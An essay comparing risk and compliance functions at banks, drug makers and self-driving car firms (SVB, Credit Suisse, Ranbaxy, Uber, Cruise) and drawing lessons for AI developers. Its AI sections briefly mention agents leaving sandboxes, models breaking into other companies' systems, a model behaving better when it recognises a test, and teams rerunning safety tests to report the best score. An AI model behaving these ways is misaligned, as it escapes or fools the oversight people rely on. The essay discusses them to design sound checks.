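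The checkers normally examine a model before its first use. They assess whether its design makes sense, compare its predictions with what later happened, and keep watching for signs that it has stopped working. If a bank urgently needs a model before the check is complete, it should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. Internal auditors judge whether this work was rigorous, but don't repeat it.

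The 2026 guidance replaced a version from 2011 and is looser in tone. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It gives detailed advice on checking models such as those used for credit scoring, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so for now banks must work out for themselves how to check a chatbot. *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* (Leung, 2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models separately.

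### Silicon Valley Bank: an empty post and a changed assumption

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited their cash. It put much of this money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rise, older bonds lose value because new ones pay more, and a bank is in trouble if depositors then want their money back.

A bank can estimate this danger from the duration of its assets and deposits, which is roughly the number of years for which each is tied up at today's interest rates. If rates rise by one percentage point, then

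loss ≈ 1% × (assets × their duration − deposits × their duration).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank has $200 billion of assets with a duration of four years and $180 billion of deposits with a duration of one year. If interest rates rose by one percentage point, it would lose about $6.2 billion in value. If its managers instead assumed that depositors would stay for three years, the estimated loss would fall to $2.6 billion, although the bank's assets would be the same.

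Silicon Valley Bank did something similar. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review, the bank had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it responded by changing its assumptions about how long deposits would stay at the bank, rather than reducing the risk. Over the same period it removed hedges, contracts that would have protected it against rising rates. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. Regulators closed it on 10 March.

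The bank had also spent most of 2022 without a chief risk officer. Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April and left in October, and Kim Olson took over in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023). In the meantime, a committee of senior risk staff ran the department. Many of them were new and still assessing the department's condition, as the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes. Supervisors could have cited the bank for breaking the rule requiring a chief risk officer, but they did not because it was looking for one.

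The widely discussed vacancy explains only part of the failure, because the bank had a chief risk officer for most of the years in which it exceeded its limits. The chief executive decided to replace her after supervisors and the bank concluded that she lacked the experience for a bank of that size. Clifford Rossi, a former risk chief of a Citigroup lending unit, told ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) that his own post had been empty for eight months before he took it. He was also struck by how little risk expertise the directors on SVB's risk committee appeared to have.

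The risk officer was formally well protected. She reported to that committee, which could also hire and dismiss her, according to Fortune (2023). But in May 2022 supervisors found serious faults in the board's oversight, the risk programme and internal audit, so the people who should have noticed a weak risk officer were also doing their jobs poorly. One director told supervisors that controls always lag behind growth.

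The bank could have required someone outside its treasury department to approve any new assumption that would make a breach disappear. This might have helped more than appointing a risk officer sooner. The reviewer could have asked why technology companies would leave their deposits alone for longer just as rates were rising and their funding was drying up. The idea was not new, because the 2011 guidance on checking models was already in force. Supervisors did not issue a formal finding on the bank's interest-rate modelling until November 2022.

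Approval would still have needed the support of the bank's leaders. Correcting the model would have revealed the breach, and fixing it would have reduced profits. The bank tied senior managers' pay to short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. A strong risk officer would probably have helped, but only if the directors had been willing to accept lower profits in 2022.

The Federal Reserve was partly judging its own work in this review, which is a reason for caution, but it blamed its supervisors as well as the bank. In March 2026 the Fed said it had hired an outside party to examine the bank's failure again, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure to be conducted* (2026).

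### Credit Suisse: risk staff who did not stop a client

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion on a single client, Archegos, in March 2021, even though the bank had a risk department, risk limits and systems that detected breaches of them. Archegos invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, and used money borrowed from several banks to take enormous positions in shares.

A bank protects itself against such a client by demanding margin, which is cash or other collateral that the bank keeps if the client can't pay. The bank's loss is then roughly the fall in the value of the position minus the margin. In a hypothetical case where a client holds $10 billion of shares and defaults after they fall by 30%, the bank loses $500 million if the margin was 25% and $2 billion if it was 10%. Clients prefer to post less margin, and accepting less costs the bank nothing until the shares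 fall.

Credit Suisse's directors hired the law firm Paul, Weiss (2021) to investigate, and it conducted more than 80 interviews. The firm found that the bank's systems had identified the risks but that the unit serving hedge funds had "systematically ignored" them, as Bloomberg reported. Days before Archegos defaulted, the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to it. *What does Credit Suisse investigation into Archegos fiasco reveal?* (Moharkan, 2021) quotes a finding that the bank failed to control breaches of its limits "across both lines of defense", meaning the business unit and the risk department.

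Responsibility was also unclear, because two people jointly headed the business and each believed the other was running it, according to Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse’s Archegos disaster*. The most senior managers did not know how much the bank had at stake until Archegos collapsed (Hetzner, 2021, *Credit Suisse report into $5.5 billion Archegos loss*). So the warning did not get past people who were reluctant to upset a client.

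The lawyers found no evidence of fraud, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Credit Suisse's Archegos post mortem slams management* (2021). A bank that chooses and pays its own investigator may get a gentler report than it deserves, but British and American regulators later reached similarly harsh conclusions about how Credit Suisse ran the business, according to *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess*.

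More risk staff with the same habits would probably have recorded more breaches without stopping any. A deadline might have worked better. The business could have had, say, five days after a client exceeded a limit to collect more margin or shrink the position, before the decision passed automatically to an executive outside the business. The bank could also have required that executive's signature before returning collateral to a client over its limit. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts follows the same logic.

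### Whether stronger risk officers reduce losses

Two spectacular failures say little about how well risk officers usually perform. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they collected six facts about each company from its public filings:

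- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- that person's pay, excluding shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay
- whether an independent director on the risk committee had financial experience
- whether the committee met more often than average

They combined the six facts into an index using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that weights each fact so that the score captures as much as possible of how the facts vary together. This meant they didn't have to decide for themselves how much a highly paid risk officer matters compared with a busy committee.

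The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% across the sample. The table gives the difference in tail risk associated with an index one standard deviation higher, which is a typical gap between companies.

| Comparison | Difference in tail risk |
|---|---|
| Between companies, 2007 and 2008 | 10.6% lower |
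| Between companies, 1995 to 2010 | 5.4% lower |
| Within the same company over time, 1995 to 2010 | 13.2% lower |

These are percentages of the tail risk itself. Even the largest would only reduce a typical bad day's fall from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

Companies with a higher index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans during it. The estimated coefficient is −0.019, and one standard deviation of the index over the whole period is about 0.28, so the difference is

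0.019 × 0.28 ≈ 0.005,

or half a percent of the company's assets. That is a lot, since bad loans averaged 0.8% of assets over the whole period, though they were more common in the crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli warn that the crisis figures compare different companies with one another and don't apply to normal years.

A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and hire a powerful risk officer, in which case the officer might make no difference. Some of the study's evidence supports this objection. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in later years, and they did not strengthen them more than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's habits influence both its risks and its controls.

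Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with the objection in several ways. They related each year's risk to the previous year's index, and they compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent culture of caution. But a company that becomes more cautious, for instance after a new chief executive arrives, can cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time.

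To deal with that, Ellul and Yerramilli used the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 among other companies of similar size. This rise helped to predict a company's later index, and they argue that it should not otherwise affect the company's risk a few years later. Using only the part of the index that this rise predicted, they again found that a stronger function went with lower risk, though the result was only marginally significant. However, a 1999 law that loosened restrictions on banks may have changed both the controls and the risks of companies of similar size. Ellul and Yerramilli accept that the two explanations are difficult to separate and think both play a part.

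Balasubramanyan and colleagues had a cleaner test, because the Dodd-Frank Act forced some banks to create a risk committee or appoint a chief risk officer whether or not they were cautious. Using data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015, they compared the change in risk at the banks forced to act with the change at banks that already complied. If risk fell equally in both groups, they would not attribute the fall to the new committees or officers. They also compared banks just above the law's size threshold with banks just below it.

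They found that risk fell substantially after the law passed, but neither comparison showed that the committees or the risk officers had reduced it. One comparison even gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased risk. The result applies best to banks near the size thresholds, and other parts of the same law may have hidden a small effect from the committees or officers.

The two studies can both be right, because they measured different things. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted any executive with "risk" in their title, while Ellul and Yerramilli also measured the officer's rank and pay and the quality of the board's committee. A bank that appoints a risk officer only because the law requires it may give that officer little power. Ellul and Yerramilli mention David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, who tried to alert senior managers to the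 dangers of subprime loans but could not restrain them. Even so, the later study gives good reason to suspect that caution explains part of the earlier result.

Two other studies, both cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, also suggest that access and power matter. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. Hines and Peters concluded that the risk committees financial companies formed voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic.

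A risk officer may even do harm. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin argue in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) that chief risk officers encouraged banks to use new and untested derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets. One reason is that risk officers tried to maximise profit for a given amount of risk. Pernell said in an American Sociological Association press release that they therefore reduced banks' safety margins and took risk up to the allowed limits. According to a University of Toronto account of the study, other managers may also have worried less about risk once that was somebody else's job.

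### What AI developers could copy

The bank studies give AI developers little reason to expect much from the title of risk officer alone. Anthropic has a dedicated risk officer, but outsiders would still want to know the officer's rank, whether the directors meet the officer without the chief executive, and how often a decision has changed after the officer objected.

The banks' three conditions for checking a model (expertise, independence and standing) suit AI safety tests well. A developer could apply them through two rules that don't depend on financial data. One would require a researcher who had not built a test to examine it before anyone relied on the result. The other would treat a change to a test's assumptions as seriously as a change to the AI model. If a model crosses a danger threshold and later passes because someone has redefined the threshold, a person outside the team should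 have to approve the new definition.

AI developers would find it much harder to copy the way banks check predictions against results. A bank might estimate that it will lose more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred. In a year of 250 trading days it should see two or three such days, and if it sees twelve, the estimate is almost certainly wrong. An AI developer might estimate that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%. The probability of ten years without one is about 90% if that estimate is right and 60% if the true chance is 5%, so a decade without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

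Developers could get more data from smaller failures, such as agents that leave a sandbox or filters that stop working. A team could predict how often these will happen, and an independent checker could compare the prediction with the log. This would reveal a careless developer sooner than waiting for a disaster would. However, banks' experience shows the limits of past data. When Wachovia failed in 2008, depositors withdrew about $10 billion over eight days. Silicon Valley Bank would have had no reason, based on that history, to expect its depositors to withdraw four times as much in one day.

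AI has no close equivalent to bank capital rules. A bank must fund part of its business with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer, and riskier assets generally require more of it. When a bank's risk officer rates a loan as more dangerous, the loan can therefore become more expensive for the bank to make. A researcher at an AI developer who rates a model as more dangerous can usually only try to persuade colleagues, unless the safety framework requires stronger safeguards at that rating. Even if developers had to hold capital, none could hold enough to pay for the worst outcomes it describes.

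Banks also have supervisors who can read their confidential records and demand that they fix problems. Such supervisors would be harder to create for AI than written rules, even if the industry sets up a proposed standards body modelled on financial self-regulation. The team supervising Silicon Valley Bank grew from about eight people to twenty in 2021. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems, but it failed before they delivered the agreement. The delay was partly because the bank was still making money and its weaknesses had not yet caused losses. An AI supervisor would face the same difficulty with a profitable developer whose models had not yet done serious harm.

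## Drug makers: staff who can refuse a release

US rules require drug makers to have staff who can refuse to release a product, whereas a bank's risk officer usually has to persuade someone else to act. Two other groups, one inside the company and one outside it, watch for harm during trials and after a medicine goes on sale.

### The quality unit

The federal regulation in eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* requires a drug maker to have a unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels and finished drugs. The unit also approves test limits, reviews production records, and approves or rejects drugs that contractors make for the company. The regulation doesn't protect the unit's staff from dismissal. It also doesn't specify who appoints them, so in practice their employer does.

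A manager who ships a batch that the quality unit has rejected is probably breaking the law. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* explains that a drug counts as "adulterated" if the company broke the manufacturing rules while making it, so prosecutors don't have to find anything wrong with the tablets. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, check who signed for each batch. In one inspection finding published by FDAnews, someone outside the quality unit had approved the manufacturing and testing records for a batch of anaesthetic cream and then released it.

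In a drug factory, the staff who judge a batch also decide whether to release it, whereas risk staff in the three lines model only advise an executive, who decides. Giving them this power works partly because the company sets the test limits in advance, so they rarely have to weigh a danger against a launch date.

Suppose that 70% of the drug in a batch of tablets dissolves within 30 minutes, when at least 80% should (both figures are invented). A chemist first looks for a laboratory mistake, such as a badly prepared solution, and keeps the failed result whether or not there was one. If the chemist finds none, the quality unit rejects the batch, and staff lock it away from the stock awaiting shipment.

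Investigators then read the batch record, which lists each step and who performed and checked it, and trace the fault to a worn part in a tablet press. The FDA's manufacturing rules, *Part 211 Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals*, require them to extend the investigation to any other batches and drugs that the fault may have affected, including those already sold. If a batch on sale also fails, the company has three working days to alert the FDA, according to *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (Florence, Luce and colleagues, 2013). Engineers replace the part, the quality unit approves a new inspection schedule for the press, and the laboratory runs extra tests on the next few batches to see whether the repair worked.

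### A side effect, from the doctor to the regulator

Some harms appear only after thousands of people have taken a medicine. A company that sells one in the European Union must therefore appoint a qualified person to run its safety monitoring, according to *GVP*, a glossary entry by the consultancy QbD Group. This person oversees the safety record of the company's products, and the authorities must be able to reach them at any hour, according to training slides from DCVMN (2019), a network of vaccine makers in developing countries.

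In a hypothetical case, a doctor tells a sales representative that a patient developed liver failure after starting a new blood-pressure pill. The representative passes the report to the safety staff, who classify it as serious because the patient's life was in danger, and ask the doctor for test results and the patient's other medicines. EU law gives the company 15 days to send a serious case to EudraVigilance, the regulators' shared database, and 90 days to send a non-serious one. The deadline is counted from when anyone at the company knows of an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction.

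The qualified person has no legal power to withdraw the pill. But a manager who doubts that it caused the liver failure can't lawfully hold back the report, and can only add that opinion to it. A suspicion is enough to require a report, so nobody has to prove that the pill was the cause before the regulator learns of the case. The regulator can then compare the case with reports the manager may never have seen, from other doctors and countries.

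### The committee that sees trial results first

In many drug trials, neither patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. This keeps their hopes from influencing the results, but it also makes some dangers hard to see. A doctor can learn very little about a drug's safety from one heart attack in a 70-year-old. Suppose, though, that 30 patients taking the drug have heart attacks, compared with 15 in a placebo group of the same size. If the drug made no difference, a split at least this unfavorable to the drug would occur only about 2% of the time. Someone has to know which patients took the drug to notice this.

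A data monitoring committee reviews a trial's results while the trial is running. The sponsor, usually the company running the trial, normally appoints the committee's members, most of them doctors and statisticians. In its draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the FDA recommends that members have no continuing financial tie to the sponsor beyond their fee, and warns against choosing people with strong views on the treatment. As a rule, only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its figures see results for each group during the trial.

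Before they see any results, the committee and the sponsor agree on a charter that sets out how often the committee meets and what it may recommend. They also plan the statistics in advance, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has about a 14% chance of at least one if the committee applies it five times at equal intervals. Committees usually accept a higher risk of a false alarm when stopping a trial for apparent harm than when stopping it because the drug seems to work.

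The committee can only make recommendations, and the sponsor decides whether to follow them. However, the sponsor must investigate whether a safety recommendation reveals something it has to report to the FDA, and the ethics boards overseeing the trial must be told of significant new information. An executive can therefore overrule the committee but would find it hard to do so secretly. The main weakness is that US rules require a committee only for certain emergency research on patients who can't consent, although the FDA strongly recommends one wherever patients risk death or serious illness.

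### Ranbaxy: required departments with false records

Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug maker, had quality staff, written procedures and internal auditors. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) reconstructs what happened there from interviews and more than 1,000 confidential documents. In August 2004 the head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked an engineer, Dinesh Thakur, to compare the company's test data with what it had told regulators. Ten days of work produced a first report to the chief executive, Brian Tempest.

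That October Kumar told Tempest, the chairman and other directors that the data for "more than 200 products in more than 40 countries" were partly fabricated. He proposed withdrawing the affected drugs, repeating the tests and informing regulators. According to The Week's *Capping a scandal* (2019), someone asked the company secretary, the officer who normally keeps a board's minutes, to leave the room before the presentation. The directors offered no support, and Kumar resigned within two days.

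Three months later, internal auditors began what they called a routine review of Thakur's department and stayed for ten weeks. The company then accused Thakur of visiting pornographic websites at work. Thakur, who says the company's computer staff planted the evidence, resigned in April 2005. A former Ranbaxy official disputes part of Thakur's story, saying managers ordered the inquiry because they hadn't known about the misconduct. Even if that is true, the chief executive and several directors knew about it by October 2004.

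The FDA had inspected the company's Paonta Sahib plant in December 2004, two months after Kumar's presentation, and found nothing wrong. Thakur wrote to the agency after leaving the company, and when inspectors returned in February 2006, they knew from his information where to look.

| What the records showed | What had happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Full test data for drugs sold in Brazil | Ranbaxy had fully tested 8 of 163 products | Thakur's team compared the data with the filings |
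| Shelf-life tests at 3, 6 and 9 months | Staff often did them all within a few days | Ranbaxy corrected its reports after the 2006 inspection |
| Samples kept at the required temperature | Some spent months in a refrigerator | Inspectors found the samples |
| Supervisors had checked that equipment was clean | The supervisors were not at the plant that day | Inspectors read the security log at the gate |

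Drugs generally break down more slowly in a refrigerator, so a sample kept there can pass a test that the same drug would fail if kept in a patient's bathroom cabinet. In a letter to Ranbaxy's chief executive, the FDA (2009) noted that all 129 samples in one audit had passed their tests, but that all 171 related reports had a wrong test date.

In its *Warning Letter* (2008), FDA asked why the quality unit, which reviewed records like these, had not noticed the supervisors' absence. One supervisor had believed it was enough to read and sign the paperwork at another site. Ranbaxy replied that the gate log was never meant to be accurate, but relied on the same log elsewhere in its answer. A reviewer who sees only the batch record can confirm that every box is signed, but needs a second record, kept by someone with no interest in the result, to check whether the signatures are true.

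Ranbaxy also had no working patient-safety department until 2005, according to Eban, and patient complaints piled up in boxes. In January 2003 the company learned that a batch of its acne drug Sotret had failed a test, but it kept distributing the batch in the United States for another 13 months.

In May 2013, eight and a half years after Kumar's presentation, Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies and the company agreed to pay $500 million. Prosecutors charged no executives and, according to CBS News' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty*, did not allege that the drugs had hurt anyone, though with records this poor, few people could have shown it. Florence and colleagues write that the two sides put the company's gain from the crimes at $100 million, while the criminal part of the penalty was $150 million. On those two figures alone, the crimes would be profitable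 on average if the chance of getting caught was below two thirds. The civil payment of $350 million lowers that threshold, but a long delay makes any penalty a weaker deterrent.

Better escalation inside Ranbaxy would have achieved little, because Kumar and Thakur had already noticed the problem and reported it to top executives. A larger quality department under the same executives might only have signed more false records. Pressure came slowly, from outside the company. The FDA gave almost three months' notice of the 2006 inspection and kept approving some of the company's drugs. Thakur received about $48.6 million of the settlement under a law that rewards whistleblowers, but he did not know such rewards existed when he first contacted the FDA. The prospect of a reward may matter more to later whistleblowers, so it is worrying that OpenAI's old agreements allegedly asked staff to give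 up such rewards.

A 2012 court settlement required Ranbaxy to hire an outside auditor and create an office of data reliability, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (*U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*). RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reported that the new office had to review data before the company submitted it to the FDA.

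### Whether better quality management improves results

Researchers at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland have studied quality management at drug factories for years, partly with FDA money. Friedli (2021) describes a database of about 390 production sites and 110 testing laboratories. Plants that scored well on ten quality measures tended to have stronger quality systems and better business results, while poor scores were associated with manufacturing problems, according to Citeline's *FDA Lauds St. Gallen's Findings On 10 Metrics For Ensuring Drug Quality*.

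For a later survey, Ritz and Friedli aimed to collect data from around 2,000 plants in 52 countries, though the number of usable replies matters more than that target. Fellows, Friedli and colleagues, a group that included FDA staff, found in *Benchmarking the Quality Practices of Global Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* that plants with more advanced quality practices in technical production also had better delivery performance. Reliable delivery helps prevent drug shortages, but the finding does not show that fewer patients came to harm.

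These studies have other limits. They rely heavily on what plants report about themselves, so Ranbaxy, which invented data, might have scored well. Plants that volunteer for a comparison may also be better run than those that don't. Profitable plants can afford better quality management, so profit may lead to quality rather than the reverse. The St. Gallen group also carries out improvement projects for drug companies, which gives it an interest in finding that such projects are profitable.

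Department size is a poor measure of how well a company manages quality or compliance. *Shaping the Future of Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Quality*, by Bernasconi, Friedli and Calnan, reports that plants with weaker quality systems have a larger share of quality staff. A plant that makes more mistakes needs more people to catch them. Similarly, an AI developer that doubled its compliance staff might be improving its controls or dealing with more failures.

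### A quality unit for AI models

An AI developer would need a quality unit's approval to release each model or change the test limits. The unit could refuse a model that failed a test, or one whose testers had skipped a test or lost the results. Like its counterpart at a drug maker, it would also be responsible for contractors' work, so it might have caught the badly configured test environments at Meta and Google.

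A drug plant that makes 200 batches a year loses half a percent of its output when it rejects one, but an AI developer that releases two major models a year would lose half of its output by refusing one. The head of the unit would therefore face enormous pressure to approve, and would need the protection from dismissal that Meta's privacy officers have and US quality staff lack. The company could also split up each decision, for example by letting the unit approve a model for ordinary users but withhold its ability to run for days without supervision.

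A qualified person for AI safety would collect reports of serious incidents from staff, customers and outside researchers, and send them to a regulator within a fixed time, as some AI laws now require. With a 15-day limit, a regulator could have received a report on Gemini's May break-ins by mid-June, provided Google understood them at the time. The regulator would still have had to warn other developers promptly.

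The monitoring committee is harder to copy. A drug company can wait until the end of a trial to see the results, but engineers need some of a model's test results to improve it. A committee could still keep other tests secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them, and meet at fixed points in a training run with limits agreed in advance. A trial committee is normally in place before the first patient enrols, whereas METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's records only after the Hugging Face intrusion.

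Critics of this comparison can reply that medicine has agreed measures of harm. Doctors can count deaths and heart attacks, and chemists can measure how fast a tablet dissolves. AI researchers still disagree about what their tests measure, and a model may behave better because it recognises a test. A trial committee can also compare patients on a drug with similar patients who aren't taking it, but nobody can compare the world with an AI model to the same world without it. A quality unit that applied disputed tests strictly could block harmless models, approve dangerous ones and give the public false confidence in both decisions.

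This is a serious objection to treating a quality unit's approval as proof that a model is safe, and to copying the committee's statistical stopping rules for rare disasters. It has less force against incident reports, because staff can recognise that a model has broken into another company's systems without agreeing on how to measure its hacking skill. It also leaves room for a narrower power to refuse a release, because even reviewers who don't know whether a model is safe can tell whether its developers ran the tests they promised, or whether a safety case relies on a test that nobody ran.

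Of the drug makers' practices, checks that records are true transfer best to AI developers, who may need them just as much. RAPS reported that the FDA found evidence at two plants of another Indian drug maker, Wockhardt, that staff ran unofficial "trial" tests before the official ones and manipulated the final results. An AI team could similarly run a safety test several times and report only the best score. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a noisy test, three attempts give it a 49% chance of passing at least once. A reviewer could catch this by comparing the reported tests with the computing logs, much as the FDA's inspectors compared signatures with the log at the factory gate.

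## Self-driving cars: Uber and Cruise

Uber's self-driving unit and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, resembled AI developers more closely than any bank or drug maker does. Both were young, grew quickly and tested unfinished software on the public. After each had a serious accident, investigators got access to its internal records.

### Uber's fatal test crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated for almost two years. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest account of the crash.

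The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and with each change it discarded the record of where she had been. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Engineers had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and a car at 40 mph travels almost 60 feet in that time. They had also programmed it not to brake hard at all if that would only soften a crash.

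Uber relied on the operator to step in. She was streaming a television show on her phone, had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

Uber had already removed two other protections. The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or reduced its force, according to Volvo's simulations. Uber had switched it off because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Together, these decisions left one person's monitoring as the last protection. People do such tedious tasks badly, and they watch an automated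 system less closely the more rarely it fails, a tendency known as automation complacency.

Nobody at Uber had the job of looking at these decisions together. The unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also had a safety manager's duties, and so had to judge the risks of the operations they ran. They had no experience in safety management.

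Uber did have a way to check on its operators, because a camera in each car filmed them. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, whom Uber had rewarded for good performance a few months earlier. If she spent a third of a trip looking down, a supervisor who checked ten random moments would have had a

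1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 98%

chance of seeing it at least once.

Uber's managers had also received a written warning five days before the crash, when Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing group, emailed the head of the unit, other executives and lawyers. According to Corbett's *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (2018), Miller wrote that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February" and that some operators seemed to lack proper training. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) adds that he proposed putting a second person back in each car. Efrati's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* reports that the email also described the software as dangerous.

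The warning therefore reached people with authority, as the two employees' emails did at OpenAI. Five days was little time to overhaul the test programme, but Uber could have suspended it. Uber had a better opportunity in the autumn of 2017, when it decided to use one operator per car. If that change had needed a safety manager's approval, the manager could have listed the remaining protections and found that the Volvo's automatic braking was already switched off. Keeping the second operator or watching the recordings would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, and neither required better software.

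Executives who wanted more cars on the road might have overruled such a manager. Uber spent about $2.5 billion on self-driving cars in five years (Efrati, *Infighting, 'Busywork,' Missed Warnings*), so its executives had a strong reason to want quick results. The NTSB also listed contributing causes outside the company, including Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly while under the influence of drugs.

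### What Uber changed

Uber stopped its road tests the next day. It later closed the Arizona programme and laid off almost 300 workers, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*. When it resumed testing in self-driving mode that December, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 mph, down from 45 mph.

Each car again carried two employees, and a new camera sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also left the Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber's engineers had solved the interference problem by changing the frequency of their own radars, so the company could have kept this protection all along if someone had insisted. Uber set up a safety department separate from the developers and let any employee ask for testing to stop.

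In 2019 the NTSB concluded that these changes had begun to deal with the problems. It recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The agency later rated Uber's response "Exceeds Recommended Action", which only five other highway recommendations had earned since 2010. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, discussed this result in an interview with Aurora (2021), the company that had bought Uber's self-driving unit.

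Aurora had an interest in publicising the praise, but the investigators gave the rating. The rating is good evidence that a fast-growing technology company can build a serious safety function within a few years. It is weaker evidence that the function prevented accidents, because cars circling a one-mile loop at low speed would rarely have had a serious one anyway.

### What Cruise told its regulators

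Unlike Uber's unit, Cruise had senior lawyers and a government-affairs team who were closely involved in what went wrong. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit. One reason it gave was that the company had not disclosed the dragging.

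Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. Their report, which Cruise (2024) filed with another California regulator, describes how the news spread through the company. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, posted in a chat channel with 77 employees that the car had moved again after stopping, and confirmed to a colleague that the woman seemed to have been underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where staff discussed this, and senior leaders discussed it soon afterwards.

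That day Cruise briefed officials in its usual way, by playing a video and waiting for questions.

| Audience | What they saw | What Cruise told them about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | The full video, with connection problems | Nothing |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | A video that froze or stopped before the dragging | Nothing |
| DMV | Disputed, but probably the full video with connection problems | Nothing |
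| City transport, police and fire departments | The full video, clearly | They discussed it fully |
| Journalists | A video that stopped before the dragging | That the car had stopped immediately |

The city departments' meeting supports Cruise's claim that it was not trying to hide the dragging, since officials who had a clear view of the video could ask about the dragging. It also means what a regulator learned depended on Wood's home internet connection. NHTSA received the full video less than three hours after its meeting, but the DMV had to ask for its copy a week later.

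Not all the staff who briefed officials knew about the dragging. Prashanthi Raman, a vice president for government affairs, met the mayor's adviser without knowing about it. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, said he left the DMV meeting unaware of it. Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, knew about it. Notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting record her view that it was the "biggest issue candidly", and the team drafted an answer in case anyone asked. The talking points for the DMV meeting two hours later did not mention the dragging, although Fenrick and Wood both attended. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that some staff learned of the dragging only while watching the video with officials.

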